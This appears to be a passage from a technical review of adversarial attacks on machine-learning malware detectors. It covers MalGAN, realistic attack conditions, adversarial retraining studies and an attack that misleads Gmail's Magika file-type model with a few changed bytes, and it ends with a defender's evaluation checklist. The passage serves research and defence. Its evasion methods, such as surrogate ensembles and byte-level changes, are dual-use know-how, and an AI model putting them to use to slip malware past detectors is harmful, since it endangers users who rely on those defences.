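For example, suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags sums of 0 or more, and a malware sample has a sum of 3. Adding a feature with a weight of −3.5 would lower the sum to −0.5, and the detector would miss the malware. But if the code needed to add that feature also introduces one with a weight of +1, the sum is 0.5 and the detector still flags the program. Such side effects can also help the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

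Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker can build a program that evades a detector only if the allowed changes can produce a feature vector that evades it. Such a vector is enough if the attacker can also turn every allowed vector into a real object with exactly those features. Attackers can often do this with images, because they can set each pixel separately, but usually not with software. MalGAN's near-zero detection rates therefore show that evasive feature vectors exist, but not that evasive programs do.

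A monotone detector's guarantee extends more easily to real programs. If the detector flags a malware sample, it also flags every modified version of that sample, as long as the modifications and their side effects only add features.

### What makes an attack realistic

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- **Available changes.** The attacker can make every change automatically in a real program.
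- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered program still does what the original did.
- **Plausibility.** An analyst who inspects the program would take it for an ordinary one.
- **Survival of preprocessing.** The changes remain after the defender has cleaned the input, for example by removing code that never runs.

MalGAN's addition-only rule approximates the first two conditions, and Hu and Tan do not test the others. In Podschwadt and Takabi's test on Android apps, MalGAN changed almost half of the features, which could easily look odd to an analyst. Grosse and colleagues' additions to the Android manifest preserve behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender can find and remove unused permissions.

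However, attacks can meet all four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from benign apps to Android malware and attacked two linear detectors, an ordinary support vector machine and SecSVM, a version with limited weights. They used about 170,000 apps and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Every altered app that their software produced evaded detection, but this 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the software failed. Most of the altered apps took less than 100 seconds to make. The researchers designed the added code never to run, but their test checked only that the altered apps installed and started.

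Evading SecSVM took more added features than evading the ordinary detector, but the resulting apps differed little in size and other statistics, so the number of added features is a poor measure of how hard an attack is in practice. *PAD* also reports that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary tests on Android features. At least for Android detectors with binary features, the inverse feature-mapping problem seems to slow attackers down more than it stops them.

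### Whether unrealistic examples help in training

Defenders may train on feature vectors for a practical reason, which is that realistic examples take much longer to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) measured an average of 45.3 seconds per example for AIMED, a realistic attack that edits Windows malware and checks in a sandbox that it still works. PGD, a gradient-based attack that changes only the vector, took 0.002 seconds.

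To find out whether the examples that take little computation to make are good enough, they altered 1,500 malware samples with each of several attacks and retrained a random forest once on each set. Besides AIMED and PGD, they used MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature values, with and without rules that keep the features consistent with one another. The table shows how well each forest then detected malware altered by AIMED.

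| Training examples from | Examples that obey the rules | Accuracy on unaltered programs | Detection of AIMED's malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test used about 1,070 malware samples, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points. The easily generated examples therefore made no measurable difference, even when they obeyed the rules, and using 6,000 of them instead of 1,500 didn't help either. MoEvA2 changed mainly features that record byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many import features and changed 266 features in every example.

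The same researchers got the opposite result with detectors of botnet traffic, the network activity of hijacked computers. None of PGD's examples satisfied the rules for real traffic, but training on them raised detection of realistically altered traffic from 0%, 70.84% and 84.85% on the three datasets to 100% on all of them. Training on realistic examples worked equally well but reduced accuracy more. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 79.96% to 71.91% with realistic examples, but only to 78.75% with PGD's.

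Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved the samples. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between PGD and the realistic attack was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, but 0.39 for malware. For botnet traffic, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port.

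AIMED also made much larger changes than PGD. Relative to the distance from the original malware to the nearest benign program, AIMED's changes averaged 42 and PGD's only 0.02. PGD's examples may have failed because they were too weak, and not only because they were unrealistic. MalGAN makes much larger changes than PGD, and Dyrmishi and colleagues tested no generative network, so their result doesn't show how useful MalGAN's output would be for retraining.

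In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained three Android detectors on either altered feature vectors or altered apps, then tested them against altered apps. Retraining on vectors helped less than retraining on apps, or not at all, and the gap between the two methods reached 96%. Some of the attacks hide suspicious strings and API calls from the detector, which changes ones to zeros in the feature vector, something an addition-only generator never does. Still, retraining on one attack that alters real apps sometimes protected against others.

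Li and colleagues trained six detectors against PGD and attacked them with MalGuise, which changes working Windows files. At false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all six were at least as easy to evade as the detector without this training. The detectors read a file as an image. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes only a few areas, so learning to resist one attack doesn't help a detector much against the other.

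The best argument for training on vectors is that the generator can add combinations of features that a real attacker can't. If a detector catches every vector that additions can produce, it also catches every real program made by additions. But training covers only a tiny sample of those vectors, and the sample may miss the ones that real programs have. Training on vectors that no program can have may also lower the detector's accuracy for no benefit.

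A defender can keep the speed of vector attacks while restricting them to more realistic changes. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) identifies features that an attacker can't change on their own without damaging the malware's function. Holding these features fixed during training removed much of the weakness against real attacks. MalGAN already keeps every feature of the original malware, so this constraint would not improve its examples. It would be more useful for a generator that also removes features, because it separates the features an attacker can remove from those the malware needs.

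In *Domain Constraints in Feature Space*, Bostani, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose adding the constraints of real Android apps to the vector attack, because altering apps takes too long for adversarial training. In a later study of Android detectors, Bostani and colleagues found that realistic adversarial examples help preserve accuracy on unaltered apps but improve robustness only under some conditions. They also found that training on more adversarial examples can help, contrary to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Both findings could be right, since extra examples are useful only if they resemble the attacks that the detector will face.

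### Whether vendors are in a "passive position"

Hu and Tan conclude that MalGAN leaves antivirus vendors in a "passive position", always reacting to malware that has already spread. Their conclusion depends on attackers knowing the detector's features, getting unlimited verdicts and receiving a copy of every update.

Knowing a detector's features matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to reuse finished adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found that examples transferred relatively poorly among three detectors, and attributed this largely to their different features. Hu and Tan's detectors all used the same features. However, an attacker can also transfer a method. Using only the detector's verdicts, REPLICANT evaded detection 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors and three feature lists. McFadden and colleagues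 first trained it on a surrogate, which is a detector the attacker controls, using different data from the target's. Transferring the learned policy gave an evasion rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than transferring samples that had evaded the surrogate.

The assumption that an attacker can get unlimited verdicts is stronger than it seems, because a real detector needs a real program for each verdict. Pierazzi and colleagues altered most of their apps in 100 seconds or less. At 100 seconds per program, one machine would need about 37 days to make the roughly 32,000 altered samples in MalGAN's single epoch of retraining. Simpler changes could be much faster, and an attacker can use more machines.

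If a vendor kept the detector on its own servers and limited each account to 100 files a day, one account would need 320 days for those 32,000 verdicts and about 36 years for the 1.3 million in MalGAN's first attack. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could do the retraining in a day and the first attack in 13 days, unless the vendor noticed. Such limits are much less useful against an attacker like REPLICANT, which needs few queries per sample.

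Even if a vendor restricts access to its detector, an attacker can train several surrogate detectors on public malware and benign programs and query them without limit. The attacker can work with feature vectors during this stage and build real programs only at the end. Keeping the model on a server therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

Labelling new malware takes time, as Hu and Tan say. According to Li and colleagues, it requires either an expert to take the program apart or a slow sandbox analysis, and neither can keep up with the number of new samples. In their data, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. Their monthly updates used 500 labelled programs, because with fewer the detector became unusable at low false-positive rates.

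But a defender who alters known malware already has the labels. Li and colleagues made MalGuise examples from their newer training malware and retrained the detector on them, which took 0.76 hours in total per monthly update. Generating the examples took about half an hour of that, with 30 processes running in parallel. The delay that Hu and Tan describe therefore applies mainly to attacks that the defender doesn't foresee, such as those that use code fragments missing from the training data.

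Hu and Tan's 0% detection rate is for a machine-learning model working alone, but antivirus products also have other layers of detection. Suppose an attack gets 99% of altered malware past the model, but a separate monitor catches 60% of the same malware by its behaviour. If the two work independently, the product still catches about 60%.

### Attacks on a production detector

Layers can also depend on each other. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes Gmail's malware detection pipeline, which first looks for known signatures. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner. An attacker who misleads Magika can get malware sent to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise it.

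Google published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so an attacker had full access to the model. On seven common file formats, Nasr and colleagues misled it in 90% of cases by changing at most 13 bytes, without breaking the format. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account. They had to get around other checks and chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the test doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

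They then asked whether Google could protect Gmail by retraining Magika with a different random seed and keeping the new version secret. The attacker knew the design and had similar training data. Examples made on one substitute model misled the secret model 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the model itself.

Changing only the seed made the attack much less successful, even though the secret model had not trained on any adversarial examples. If a defender retrains a detector on such examples and a frozen generator then evades it less often, part of the improvement may therefore come from having a different model. To separate the two effects, the defender can retrain another copy on unaltered data with a new seed and test it against the same examples from the frozen generator.

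The protection from a new seed was also temporary. When attackers trained more substitute models and looked for changes that misled all of them, they succeeded almost as often as with a direct attack. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads helped at first, but attackers with enough substitutes again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Adversarial training worked only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the attacks used in training. When attacks changed more bytes, their success rate rose to nearly 100%. Training against 10 changed bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it to below 90%.

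Nasr and colleagues had more success with a secret key. Their defence uses the key to partly scramble a file's bytes before the model reads them, so an attacker's substitute models learn from different inputs than the real model does. Even an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this version into Gmail. The defence depends on the key staying secret, so it suits servers better than software on customers' computers. An attacker who can query the model directly also does better than one who relies on substitutes.

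The 35% figure can't be used to predict results for malware detectors that use API features, because Magika identifies file types and the attack on it changed a small number of bytes. MalGAN adds more features than it needs to, which might help its examples transfer better to a retrained model.

It is also unclear how often vendors face such attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients against a production system, and that the usual explanation is that easier methods work.

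### What to check before trusting a feature-space result

A defender who has tested a retrained detector only on vectors can check the result in the following way:

1. Count how many of the generator's vectors break known rules about the features, such as totals that don't add up.
2. Obtain real altered programs from a research attack that meets the four conditions, and keep them in an isolated system. Compare their vectors with the intended ones, and look for side effects and for ones that have become zeros.
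3. Run the programs in a sandbox and through the product's normal preprocessing. Leave out any that no longer behave like the original malware.
4. Test the programs on the original detector, a copy retrained on unaltered data with a new seed, a copy retrained on vectors and a copy retrained on other realistic examples. Set all four to the same false-positive rate.
5. Repeat the attack using several surrogates trained on different data. Record how many verdicts it needs from the real detector, and compare this with what an attacker with many accounts could get.
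6. Send the programs through the whole product and record which layer catches each one.

A few hundred working programs are enough to reveal a large difference in detection rates. With 300 programs, a measured rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while the difference between realistic and unrealistic training in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test was about 19 points.
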